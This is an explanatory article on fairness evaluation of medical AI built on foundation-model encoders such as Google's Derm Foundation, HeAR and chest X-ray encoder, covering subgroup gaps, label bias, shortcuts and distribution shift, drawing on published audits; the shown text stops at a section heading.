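# Why models built on medical foundation models need their own fairness evaluation

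## What is a medical foundation model, and what is claimed about its origin?

A foundation model, or base model, is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and others then adapt to many tasks. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models coined the term in August 2021, as Niu, Wu and colleagues recount in *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026). Medical versions learn from data such as chest X-rays, tissue slides, skin photographs and recordings of coughs. A large model counts as a foundation model only if its pretraining is broad enough to support reuse across several tasks or domains, according to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review of 705 studies by Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026).

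Base models appeal to developers because they reduce the number of expert labels needed, which are scarce and expensive for medical images. *Health AI Developer Foundations* (Kiraly, Baur and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on Google's free collection of medical base models, describes tuberculosis detectors that needed only 45 training X-rays to do no worse than radiologists on outside data.

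Developers who never saw a base model's training data can therefore build many products on it. A hospital that buys one of these products may know a lot about the base model but very little about how the product performs for its older patients or its Black patients. Google's own researchers hold that the base model's record cannot supply this information, so someone must test the finished system for fairness, for each use and each patient population, wherever the base model came from.

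### From a photograph to a referral

A developer might build a tool on Derm Foundation, Google's base model for skin images, to help a general practice decide which moles to send to a dermatologist. When a nurse photographs a mole, the software scales the picture to 448 by 448 pixels. The encoder, the part of a base model that processes the input, then turns the picture into an embedding, a list of 6,144 numbers that represents the photograph. The base model does not generate a prediction or diagnosis of its own, according to Google's *Derm Foundation model card*, the public document that describes the model and its limits.

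The prediction comes from the head, a small model that the developer trains on embeddings to predict one thing, here whether a mole is malignant. Steiner and Pilgrim (2024), in *Health-specific embedding tools for dermatology and pathology*, describe the procedure. The developer runs a set of labelled images through the encoder, which yields pairs of embedding and label, and fits a lightweight classifier to the pairs. A common choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

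score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆₁₄₄z₆₁₄₄ + b))

The z's are the embedding, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. To train this head, the developer fits all 6,145 values to data from its own labelled patients. If the encoder's parameters stay fixed during this training, the encoder is called frozen. Fine-tuning is further training that also changes the encoder's parameters. Developers can use some base models without a head. For example, MedSigLIP, a newer Google encoder, can score how similar an image is to a written prompt such as "a photo of an arm with a rash".

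Suppose the model gives the mole a score of 0.12. Before the doctor can act on that score, the developer or the practice has to set a decision threshold, the score at or above which the model calls a case positive. The doctor refers the patient if the threshold is 0.10 but sends the patient home if it is 0.15. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that medical stakes should determine the threshold. If the score is a true probability, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each one given to a patient with the disease. A threshold of 5% means accepting up to nineteen.

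The downstream model is the finished system for one use case, meaning one task, in one clinical setting, for one patient population. It consists of the encoder, the head (or prompt) and the threshold, and much of what determines its behaviour happens after the base model is released. In *A Hierarchical Benchmark of Foundation Models for Dermatology*, Yuceyalcin, Yilmaz and Temelkuran (2026) ran 12,345 close-up skin images from clinics in Türkiye through ten frozen base models, some in more than one size. They trained six kinds of head on the embeddings and kept the best head for each encoder. MedImageInsights came first at separating malignant from benign lesions, with a weighted F1 score (a blend of precision and sensitivity) of 97.5%. When the task was to sort the same test images into 40 lesion types, it scored 65.5% and fell to eighth of thirteen model versions, behind MedSigLIP at 69.8%.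 The researchers also had to choose how to label some lesions. They counted actinic keratoses, which the dataset lists as indeterminate, as benign because doctors typically monitor them before cutting anything out. Another developer could decide otherwise and would end up with a different model. The benchmark has no results by patient group, so its bearing on fairness is indirect, but it does show that the best encoder for one task can fall behind others on another task.

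### Counting the errors

Most of the evidence on fairness is based on counts like those below, which come from Van Calster and colleagues' analysis of a real test of ADNEX. ADNEX is a conventional risk model, not a foundation model, that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test covered 894 women and used a threshold of 10%.

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (estimated risk 10% or more) | 414 | 164 |
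| Not flagged | 20 | 296 |
| Total | 434 | 460 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434 (95%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags, here 164 of 460 (36%). Both figures depend on the threshold. Raising it would spare some women with benign tumours an extensive operation, but the model could then miss more than the current 20 cancers.

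AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. It does not depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91, so if every woman who had cancer is paired with every woman who did not, the woman with cancer has the higher score in about 91% of the pairs.

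Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20% have the disease. ADNEX ranked the women well but underestimated their overall risk, with estimates that added up to roughly 353 cancers when there were 434. AUROC does not measure this kind of error. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold and the sensitivity would be zero.

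A subgroup gap is the difference in any of these measures between patient groups. The overall figure can hide a large gap. As a hypothetical example, if all 20 missed cancers had occurred among the 100 youngest of the 434 women with malignant tumours, sensitivity would be 80% for them and 100% for everyone else. The table would still show an overall sensitivity of 95%. Finding the 20-percentage-point gap would require knowing which group each woman belonged to and recalculating sensitivity for each group. Overall calibration can hide gaps too, and Van Calster and colleagues suggest plotting calibration separately for groups chosen in advance as one check on fairness.

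### The claim and where it comes from

Kiraly and colleagues published the Google report in November 2024. They write in the discussion section that, regardless of a model's origin, "rigorous evaluation of the final downstream model is necessary" to guarantee fairness and mitigate bias. They later specify that the evaluation should be "per use case and population".

For the point about origin, they cite Weng, Sellergren and colleagues' *An intentional approach to managing bias in embedding models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024). Weng and colleagues ask for careful design and evaluation of every prediction model trained for a specific task and setting, whether or not it is built on a general-purpose embedding. They say a diverse team that includes social scientists should do the evaluation, on patients who represent the full breadth of the population the model is intended for.

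So far, the claim rests mostly on argument. Weng and colleagues offer it as their view, drawing on data published earlier. The two documents share seven authors, so the citation adds little independent support. Google also has some interest in the claim, because it leaves testing to the companies and hospitals that use Google's free models. None of this makes the claim wrong, but it needs evidence from other sources.

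The word "guarantee" is too strong. A test can reveal a gap between subgroups but does not close it, and a test on too few patients may miss the gap altogether. The defensible reading is that evaluation is necessary. This is still a strong claim, because it means that no fact about a base model, however favourable, removes the need to test the models built on it.

Some base models are better starting points than others. Niu and colleagues warn that defects or biases in a foundation model may spread to its downstream uses, which is reason enough for a buyer to ask about the base model. But a sound base model does not guarantee a fair downstream model. A sound encoder can be paired with a head trained on a few hundred patients from one clinic, or with a threshold that suits one group and fails another. Researchers also know little yet about how the adaptation method affects different patient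 groups. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) examines this by attaching several kinds of adapter to one frozen chest X-ray encoder.

### Three things "origin" can mean

In the Google report, "origin" refers only to whether a model was built on a foundation model or some other way. In ordinary use, the origin of a base model could mean its developer, training data or training method, and each of these tempts buyers to take a different shortcut.

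A large developer with clinicians on its staff has not necessarily tested the models that others build on its encoders. Google has tested its encoders on tasks that it chose. For example, it tested Path Foundation, its model for stained tissue slides, on 11 benchmark tasks, and acknowledges in the model card that these are a limited number of the many possible ones. It cannot have tested a head that a clinic will train next year. The company's name also does not identify which encoder a model uses. Google now lists Derm Foundation among its legacy models, and on the collection's home page, *Accelerating AI development in healthcare*, it recommends MedSigLIP for new development.

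Google's MedSigLIP model card compares the company's encoders using a simple linear head on each. MedSigLIP scores higher than Derm Foundation at distinguishing 79 skin conditions, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.843, but lower than the older Path Foundation on six of eight tissue tasks. The comparison does not break the scores down by sex, age or skin tone.

The most persuasive shortcut is to assume that a model will be fair for one's own patients because its training data were large and diverse. In the launch announcement, *Helping everyone build AI for healthcare applications with open foundation models*, Thelin and Kirmizibayrak (2024) write that the models were trained on "large amounts of diverse, de-identified data". The makeup of that data varies considerably from model to model.

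Google first trained Derm Foundation on a large number of health-related images and captions from the public web, then refined the encoder on teledermatology images from the United States and Colombia, a skin cancer dataset from Australia and more public images. The images came from a mix of cameras and settings, and some were taken by clinicians and others by patients. Google names only three source countries and cautions that the model may not generalise well to other countries or patient populations. Kiraly and colleagues cite an analysis that found no statistically significant difference in performance across Fitzpatrick skin types, a scale of how skin reacts to sun. That finding applies to the classifier and patients in that analysis, and doesn't show that a classifier trained on Derm Foundation elsewhere for another task would also perform similarly across skin types.

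Google trained HeAR, a model for coughs, breaths and similar sounds, only on clips from YouTube. It ran a detector over three billion public videos and extracted 313.3 million two-second clips, about 174,000 hours of sound. The model card describes the collection as large and diverse but doesn't break it down by the age, sex or country of the people recorded. Google lists possible demographic bias among the limitations. The pretraining does seem to help with unfamiliar recording devices. On recordings from devices that were new to the model, HeAR had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.745 (a score of 1 would mean first place every time), against 0.497 for the next best encoder. A developer who expects a variety of phones therefore has a good reason to choose HeAR, but that score doesn't measure whether a tuberculosis detector works equally well for women and men.

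Path Foundation was trained on 60 million image patches, all from the 32 studies of solid tumours in The Cancer Genome Atlas, an archive run by two US government institutes. A single tissue slide can yield tens of thousands of patches, so the 60 million might represent only a few thousand slides. The patches vary in cancer type, tissue and magnification, but Google states that the slides came from a limited set of scanners and countries.

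"Diverse" may refer to devices, diseases or tissue, so a buyer who takes it to mean diverse patients is making an assumption. Even a broad mix of patients would not guarantee fair performance, because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Thelin and Kirmizibayrak acknowledge in the same announcement that models may generalise poorly when training data lack variety in patients, devices or protocols.

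A foundation model trained without human labels can still lead to a biased medical system. Google trained Path Foundation and HeAR this way, by self-supervision. HeAR, for instance, learned by reconstructing hidden pieces of a sound's spectrogram from the visible pieces. But the choice of slides or videos already favours some people over others, and developers use labels when they train a head. If clinicians in the local records diagnosed a disease later or less often in one group, the head will learn from those diagnoses, whatever the encoder learned from. For Derm Foundation, Google also used dermatologists' labels in the second stage of training. Other developers may advertise a method that lowers attribute encoding, meaning how well one can predict sex, race, age or a similar attribute from an embedding. Weng and colleagues argue that such a method can leave the finished system biased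 behind a "veneer of technical neutrality".

Google does not draw any of these inferences in its model cards. For both Derm Foundation and HeAR, it tells developers to validate every downstream application on data "appropriately representative of the intended use setting". Its examples for skin images are skin tone, age, sex and gender. For sound, they are age, sex, gender, recording device and background noise. Google goes further in the MedSigLIP card, where it calls the encoder "not a finished product" and requires independent validation of any medical software built with it. Google lists "more generalizable models" among the benefits of Derm Foundation and Path Foundation, but it is comparing them with models trained on smaller datasets, and developers still need to test on the patients they intend to serve.

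Most published studies fall short of this advice. Of the 705 adaptation studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, 173 (24.5%) had confirmed validation on independent external data, and 10 (1.4%) reported any evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

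## How can a good general embedding give unequal results for particular patients?

Developers judge an embedding by how well heads trained on it perform across many tasks and patients. Average performance can be high even when results are poor for a small group. A performance gap between groups can start in pretraining, in the data and labels that the developer collects for the head, or in the clinic, where the patients may differ from everyone in the training data. Most of the well-documented cases involve conventional medical models, but they are also relevant to heads on frozen encoders because a developer who uses a foundation model still has to choose training patients, labels and a place of use.

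### Rare patients in the pretraining data

Pretraining adjusts the encoder's parameters to lower its average error on a general task, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image. A detail that appears in one image in ten thousand barely affects that average, so the encoder may never learn to represent it. If the detail matters mostly for one group, an ill patient and a healthy patient from that group can have nearly the same embedding.

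A head on a frozen encoder can do little about this. A logistic regression head scores patients by a weighted sum of the embedding, w·z. For two patients with embeddings z and z′, the sums differ by at most the length of the weight list w times the distance between the embeddings:

|w·z − w·z′| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖z − z′‖

The head needs larger weights to separate the two patients when their embeddings are closer together, and larger weights also magnify irrelevant differences such as lighting. If the embeddings are identical, no head can distinguish the patients. Fine-tuning might make them distinguishable, but only if the developer has enough local examples of the group.

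Keeling (2023), in *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine*, calls the equivalent problem in language models "semantic haze". In the embeddings of BERT, an early Google language model, the United States lies far from other countries, while countries of the Global South cluster together, so BERT distinguishes less finely among them. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (Mehda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that learn from images and text together, gives a medical example. When English dominates pretraining, Spanish reports can lie far from English reports of the same clinical findings. A head trained on the English reports would have no examples from the region where the Spanish reports lie.

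Several datasets used to pretrain medical foundation models include few or no patients from some groups. Only 1.4% of the patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, the source of Path Foundation's slides, are Asian, according to Mehda and colleagues. RETFound, a base model for retinal images, was pretrained on 904,170 photographs of the back of the eye. About 90% came from a dataset compiled at Moorfields, a London eye hospital, and none came from South America. *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?* (2024) used Brazilian patients to test RETFound on an unfamiliar population, fine-tuning it to detect diabetic eye disease. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2024) compared three retinal models on data that included photographs of young infants with an eye disease of premature babies, a condition missing from all three models'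 pretraining data.

Thin coverage in the training data suggests a gap but doesn't prove there is one. A small haemorrhage may look much the same in retinal images from London and São Paulo, and if so, an encoder could represent it well for both. Cleaning the data does not always help. Keeling describes a large collection of web text that its developers filtered using a list of obscene words. The list included slang from LGBTQ communities, so the filter may have removed much of the ordinary conversation that a model could have used to learn how those patients speak.

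Some evidence suggests that gaps from pretraining survive adaptation. Mehda and colleagues report an audit in which researchers adapted four image-text models for chest X-rays, using methods that ranged from a linear head to full fine-tuning. Every method raised accuracy, but the gaps between demographic groups held steady or widened. The reviewers treat a fault in the encoder as a strong hypothesis rather than an established cause, because the audit covered few models and came from a workshop. Labels that are wrong more often for one group could produce the same pattern with any encoder.

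### A small or lopsided training set for the head

Foundation models make small training sets practical, but a small set may include very few patients from some groups. If one patient in ten belonged to a particular group, a training set of 45 X-rays, the size Google reported for its tuberculosis detectors, would contain only four or five from that group. If tuberculosis looked at all different in those patients, the head could hardly learn the difference from so few examples.

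A larger set can still favour the majority, because training usually minimises the error summed over all patients. Suppose a developer has 270 patients from group A and 30 from group B. If a change in the weights lowers the error by 0.01 for each patient in A and raises it by 0.05 for each patient in B, group A's total error falls by 2.7 and group B's rises by 1.5. Training will favour this change because it lowers the overall total by 1.2, even though each patient in B loses five times as much as each patient in A gains.

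Results can be unequal when the signs of disease differ between groups. Keeling gives the example of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, which is more strongly associated with stroke in women over 55 than in younger women. A stroke model trained mainly on younger women would apply the weaker association to everyone and could underestimate the risk for older women with poorly controlled diabetes. The embedding of each record might contain all the necessary information, but the head would weight it wrongly for these women.

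Rebalancing the training data sometimes makes results more equal across patient groups. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained chest X-ray models with extra weight on under-represented groups and found smaller gaps only in certain settings. Rebalancing can't correct wrong labels or misleading features.

### Labels that miss one group's illness

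The labels used to train a head often record something easier to measure than illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The extra care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs.

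Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Cost can therefore understate Black patients' need, even though sicker patients generally cost more. Possible explanations they give include barriers such as transport and work, as well as discrimination and lower trust in the health system. The algorithm reproduced the difference in cost even though the manufacturer had excluded race from its inputs.

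The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

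A fairness test that used the manufacturer's label, cost, would have missed almost all of this bias, because the algorithm was well calibrated on cost for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with measures of health.

They also trained new models on the same patients, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The same could happen with two heads on one frozen encoder. Every patient would have the same embedding in both models, so inspecting the encoder would not show which head had the worse label. Doctors, who made the final enrolment decisions, corrected little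 of the bias: 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores.

Diagnoses can be misleading labels too. Keeling notes that US screening tools for dementia are less reliable for racial minorities. If a head learned to miss the same patients the tools miss, a test against the recorded diagnoses would count those errors as correct.

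### Shortcuts in a faithful embedding

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies a disease in the training data but isn't a clinical sign of it. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drainage tube, which shows up on later X-rays. A head trained on such images could do well by detecting the tube. It would then miss untreated patients, who most need an alert. Patients from a group that waits longer for treatment would be missed more often. The angle of an X-ray can mislead in a similar way, because hospital staff often X-ray the sickest patients in bed from the front, while healthier patients stand with their backs to the machine.

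A good general encoder does nothing to prevent this and may make it easier. An embedding that is useful for many tasks should capture tubes and camera angles, since some developer will want to detect a misplaced tube. Whether those features do harm depends on how the head uses them.

Yang and colleagues tested whether age, sex and race can act as shortcuts. They used chest X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam and trained models to recognise an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an X-ray with no finding. Error rates differed between age groups by as much as 30 percentage points. The gaps tended to be larger in models that encoded the attribute more strongly, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and the "no finding" label and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. They caution that a model may encode an attribute without using it, so the correlations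 are consistent with the shortcut explanation but don't prove it.

A model can be right to use a demographic signal. Sex is a direct cause of differences in breast cancer risk, and a model that ignored it would be worse for patients. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proposes that an expert draw the causal routes between a patient's group, the image and the diagnosis, then decide which routes are fair. The fairest model is then the one that would classify best if the unfair routes did not exist. An expert can decide which routes are fair for a specific use, such as breast cancer screening or tuberculosis triage, but the supplier of an encoder would have to decide in advance for every product that anyone might build with it.

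### When the patients change

A model can also become less accurate overall without any change to the model itself. Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the groups' sensitivities:

overall sensitivity = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₖsₖ

Here, s is the sensitivity in each group and p is that group's share of the patients who have the condition. The same formula works for the FPR if p is the group's share of patients without the condition. It does not work for AUROC, which also compares patients across groups.

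A hypothetical model has a sensitivity of 0.92 in group A and 0.70 in group B. At a hospital where group A makes up 90% of the positive cases, overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.898. At a hospital where group A makes up 40%, it is 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.788. Out of every 1,000 patients with the condition, the model misses 102 at the first hospital and 212 at the second, and 180 of those 212 belong to group B. The first hospital could easily overlook the problem, because its overall sensitivity would drop only to 0.878 even if sensitivity in group B fell to 0.50.

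In this example the gap is the same size at both hospitals, and only its effect on the total changes. When a real model is used in a new place, the gap itself can grow. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to diagnose skin conditions, using 12,024 teledermatology cases from 17 sites in two US states. They measured how often the right diagnosis was among the model's top three suggestions. The difference in accuracy between the best and worst age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new cases from the same service and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

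The Google-led team then looked for differences between the American and Colombian data. The Colombian patients were somewhat older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. The mix of diseases also differed, even after the team accounted for age and sex. Among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the American data, while actinic keratosis, a sun-related skin lesion, was more common in the Colombian data. The images also differed. For one group of diagnoses in these older women, the median number of photographs per case was three in the American data and five in the Colombian data.

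Schrouff and colleagues use a formal condition to explain why this matters. Gaps in sensitivity and FPR will stay the same at a new site if

P(inputs | disease, group, old site) = P(inputs | disease, group, new site)

The model must produce similar representations for patients from the same group with the same diagnosis at both sites. If it does, a shift in the number of patients from each group, or in how many of them are ill, does not affect the gaps. The Colombian data did not meet this condition. Google trained Derm Foundation on images from both countries, which may help with the move between them, but the condition would also have to hold in a third country.

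The team saw a different pattern in intensive care. They trained a model on 17,641 patients from general medical, surgical and trauma units to predict who would stay more than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients in heart units of the same hospital system. The accuracy gap between age groups was about seven percentage points in both settings, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the heart units. Comparing only the size of the gaps would have missed this reversal. The gap between men and women grew from 1 to 2.7 points.

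They also tried to fix the model before the move by adjusting its predictions so that error rates matched across age groups in the general units. This shrank the accuracy gap in those units from 7 points to 0.8. But in the heart units, the accuracy gap grew to 11.4 points, and a combined measure of the gaps in sensitivity and FPR rose from 0.05 to 0.16. A developer who tested only in the general units would have concluded that the adjustment worked.

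This was one repair in one hospital system. Yang and colleagues examined the same problem in 3,456 models trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital. The models covered every combination of four diagnostic labels, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, several of which were designed to reduce gaps. All the models started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, so their training is closer to fine-tuning than to fitting a head to a frozen encoder.

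The corrective methods worked on Boston patients. For enlarged hearts, ordinary training left a difference of 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults in the share of cases missed, and some of the corrective methods closed that gap at a similar AUROC. The researchers then tested the models on five other collections combined. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere too, but fairness was far less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of label and patient grouping, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston only weakly predicted fairness elsewhere. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs by age, to −0.50, for collapsed lung by sex and race.

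In one of their examples, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford to recognise healthy chests misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at nearly the same rate there. In Boston, that error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, leaving a significant gap of 3.2 points. Nobody could have predicted this gap from the Stanford results, because it came from the move to Boston affecting women more than men.

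Yang and colleagues did find a better guide than the original gap. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, label and patient grouping, models with weaker attribute encoding had smaller gaps on average than models chosen for their fairness in Boston. This supports choosing models with care, but a model chosen for weaker encoding could still have a larger gap in a particular new setting. More recent work questions whether removing the information is safe. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) has the subtitle "Removing demographic information can create new bias".

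A model's performance can also vary with equipment. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, a 2026 review, describes an MRI model that performed worse on scanners from manufacturers other than GE. If the hospitals that serve poorer patients use different scanners, a weakness like this creates a gap in performance between rich and poor patients. A broader review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly left unflagged) at outside hospitals, although sensitivity stayed above 85% in most of the tests.

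Standard equipment and procedures do not guarantee equal results either. In *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model*, Alloula, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) trained a disease classifier on retinal photographs from a large British health study that followed a strict protocol. The model was strong overall but performed unfairly at certain assessment centres, and the corrective methods they tried mostly failed to help. Checking only age, sex and ethnicity would not have revealed the gap between centres.

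### Keeling's argument about causes

A buyer can judge a general-purpose model's fairness less reliably from its training data, because the model learned partly from text or images that have nothing to do with the clinic. Keeling thinks that for older medical models, which developers trained for one task on one clinical dataset, it was a reasonable working assumption that unequal results mirrored the training data. A gap usually meant that the dataset had too few patients from some group or described them wrongly, and the standard advice was to collect representative data.

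Keeling's main example is a version of BERT that uses psychiatric notes to predict violence. BERT learns in its general pretraining to associate words such as "resist" and "non-compliance" with violence, and this may well improve its predictions. But there is evidence that such words appear more often in the records of Black patients. If clinicians' bias accounts for part of the difference, the model could overpredict violence for Black patients even when the local dataset has the right number of them, no missing records and a correct label for every violent incident.

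Overprediction would show up in a calibration test. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, only 12% of Black patients might become violent, compared with 20% of other patients. (Keeling's sentence on calibration reverses the direction, which would describe underprediction.) The developer could detect the problem by comparing predictions with outcomes for each group, without first working out how the wording of the notes and the associations from pretraining had combined to cause it.

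The example is hypothetical, and Keeling states its assumptions. The bias in it still comes from the data, because it starts in biased notes and associations from other text make it worse. These associations make the link between data and bias longer and harder to trace. The argument applies most directly to language models, less to encoders trained on images with captions, and least to encoders trained on images alone.

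Keeling's second point is that some biases in language models do not appear as a difference in accuracy, so a subgroup test can miss them. A therapy chatbot that defines a family as a married man and woman with children may alienate gay patients even if its medical answers are equally correct for everyone. Such biases hardly matter for a model that only flags pneumonia on X-rays, but a developer who builds a chatbot on a base model needs to check more than sensitivity and calibration.

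### What the supplier and the developer can each see

The supplier of a base model and the developer who adapts it have access to different parts of this process.

| Where a gap can enter | Supplier of the base model | Downstream developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining coverage | Can count images by country, device and any patient details on record | Depends on what the supplier publishes |
| Training set for the head | Has no access | Can count the cases in each group |
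| Labels for the head | Has no access | Can compare them with other measures of illness |
| Shortcuts | Can test what information the embedding contains | Can test whether the head's errors follow that information |
| Distribution shift | Can test on sample datasets | Can compare training patients with those in the intended clinic |

Suppliers often know little even about which patients their pretraining data covers. Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2026) catalogued large imaging datasets suitable for training base models in *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*. The biggest, with 26.5 million eye images from the United Kingdom, records patients' ages but not their sex or race. The next two, with 25 million and 15 million images of many kinds, record none of the three. A supplier that trains on these datasets cannot say how many women or Black patients the encoder learned from.

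Developers usually work with smaller, labeled datasets that often include patient details, which makes it easier to look for gaps between patient groups. But Queiroz and colleagues note that legal, ethical and practical constraints often prevent developers from getting demographic data.

A developer who finds a gap can't tell from its size alone whether the encoder or the local data caused it. One way to investigate is to train the same kind of head on the same patients and labels with a different encoder. If the gap nearly vanishes, the first encoder probably represented those patients poorly, and the developer can switch. If the gap persists with several encoders, the local data and labels are the most likely causes, though the encoders may all represent those patients poorly because they learned from the same public collections. Only the suppliers could fix that at its source, by adding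 the missing patients to the pretraining data.

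## What did outside tests of published medical encoders find?

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared models built on Google's first chest X-ray encoder with a conventional model trained on the same patients and labels. The Imperial College London team found larger subgroup gaps in the models that used the encoder and concluded that the encoder may be unsafe for clinical applications. Tests of other encoders have also found gaps, but some of the largest figures are based on very few patients, and the studies of Google's skin encoder seem at first to contradict one another.

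### Google's first chest X-ray encoder

Google had pretrained this encoder on everyday photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India and the rest from the United States. In the second stage, the encoder learned to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, using labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Outside researchers could submit images through an online interface and get embeddings back, but they could not access the encoder's parameters.

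Glocker and colleagues tested it on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. They used 127,118 images from 42,884 Asian, Black and White patients, with 76,205 for training, 12,673 for choosing between versions of each model and 38,240 for the final test. They trained three heads on the frozen encoder, one with a single layer and two small neural networks with three and five hidden layers. Their comparison model was a DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network. It was also first trained on everyday photographs, but its developers then fine-tuned the whole network on the Stanford training images.

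In CheXpert, patients of different races also differ in age and in how often they have each disease, and either difference could look like an effect of race. The team therefore drew test sets from the 38,240 images in a way that balanced race, age and disease prevalence. For each model, they set the threshold that gave an FPR of 20% over all patients, then calculated every group's sensitivity and FPR at that threshold. They combined the two in a single number, Youden's J:

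J = sensitivity − FPR

Suppose a model has an overall sensitivity of 80% at this threshold, so J is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. If J is 11% lower in one group, it is about 0.53. The group's sensitivity might then be 73% instead of 80%, its FPR might be 27% instead of 20%, or both might be somewhat worse.

For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, J was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than each model's average over all groups, depending on the head. For the label "no finding", which marks an X-ray as healthy, J was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women. The DenseNet had much smaller gaps and was more accurate overall. In every group, the heads on Google's encoder were far worse than the DenseNet at recognising an enlarged heart. Google's encoder also had larger gaps in AUROC, so the choice of threshold cannot fully explain the differences between groups.

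These percentages describe relative changes in J, not the share of women or Black patients whom the model misdiagnosed. For "no finding", a lower J can mean that the model labels more ill women as healthy, more healthy women as ill, or both. A hospital would need the two rates separately, because the first error delays treatment and the second leads mostly to unnecessary follow-up.

Glocker and colleagues also looked for differences between groups in the embeddings. They took 1,000 patients of each race and found the directions along which the embeddings varied most. In the three directions most closely related to disease, they compared women with men and each pair of races, for a total of 12 comparisons. Ten showed a statistically significant difference for Google's encoder and four for the DenseNet. The three directions accounted for 37% of the variation in Google's embeddings and more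 than 53% in the DenseNet's. Google's embeddings carried more information unrelated to disease, as one would expect of a general-purpose encoder. The researchers accept that such differences do not necessarily cause harm, so they then tested the heads.

The size of the gaps barely depended on the head, so a more elaborate one did not solve the problem. The Stanford images and labels cannot fully explain the gaps either, since the DenseNet was trained on the same data and had smaller gaps. The encoder is the most likely source. Google's pretraining may have left it representing some patients poorly, or freezing it may have caused the gaps by preventing it from adjusting to Stanford's patients, while the whole DenseNet could adjust. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that freezing may explain part of the difference, but they could not fine-tune the encoder to find out because Google had not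 released its parameters.

The DenseNet also had an advantage because it was trained on 76,205 Stanford X-rays and tested on other Stanford X-rays, whereas Google's encoder was trained mostly on Indian ones. A hospital with only a few hundred labelled images could not have trained such a DenseNet, so the comparison does not show which approach would be fairer there. Testing a second frozen encoder with the same heads would have better shown whether Google's pretraining was at fault. The team tested only one foundation model and knew too little about its training data to trace the cause. They suspect that having mostly Indian patients in that data contributed to the gaps between races.

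Google's developers had used CheXpert to show that the encoder worked on new data. Users had not learned of these gaps from those results, which is a practical reason to test each downstream model by group. In the Radiological Society of North America's news report *AI Chest X-Ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), Glocker said of pretraining data, "Dataset size alone does not guarantee a better or fairer model."

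The 2023 figures are for an encoder that Google now keeps for older projects and for comparison. Kiraly and colleagues list two successors, ELIXR-C and ELIXR-B, which learned from X-rays together with their reports and have a higher average AUROC on public datasets. Google has also released model weights for its chest X-ray collection, so developers are no longer limited to using a frozen encoder through an interface. Neither the average AUROC nor the 2023 result shows whether the successors have smaller gaps for women or Black patients.

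### CheXzero and the radiologists

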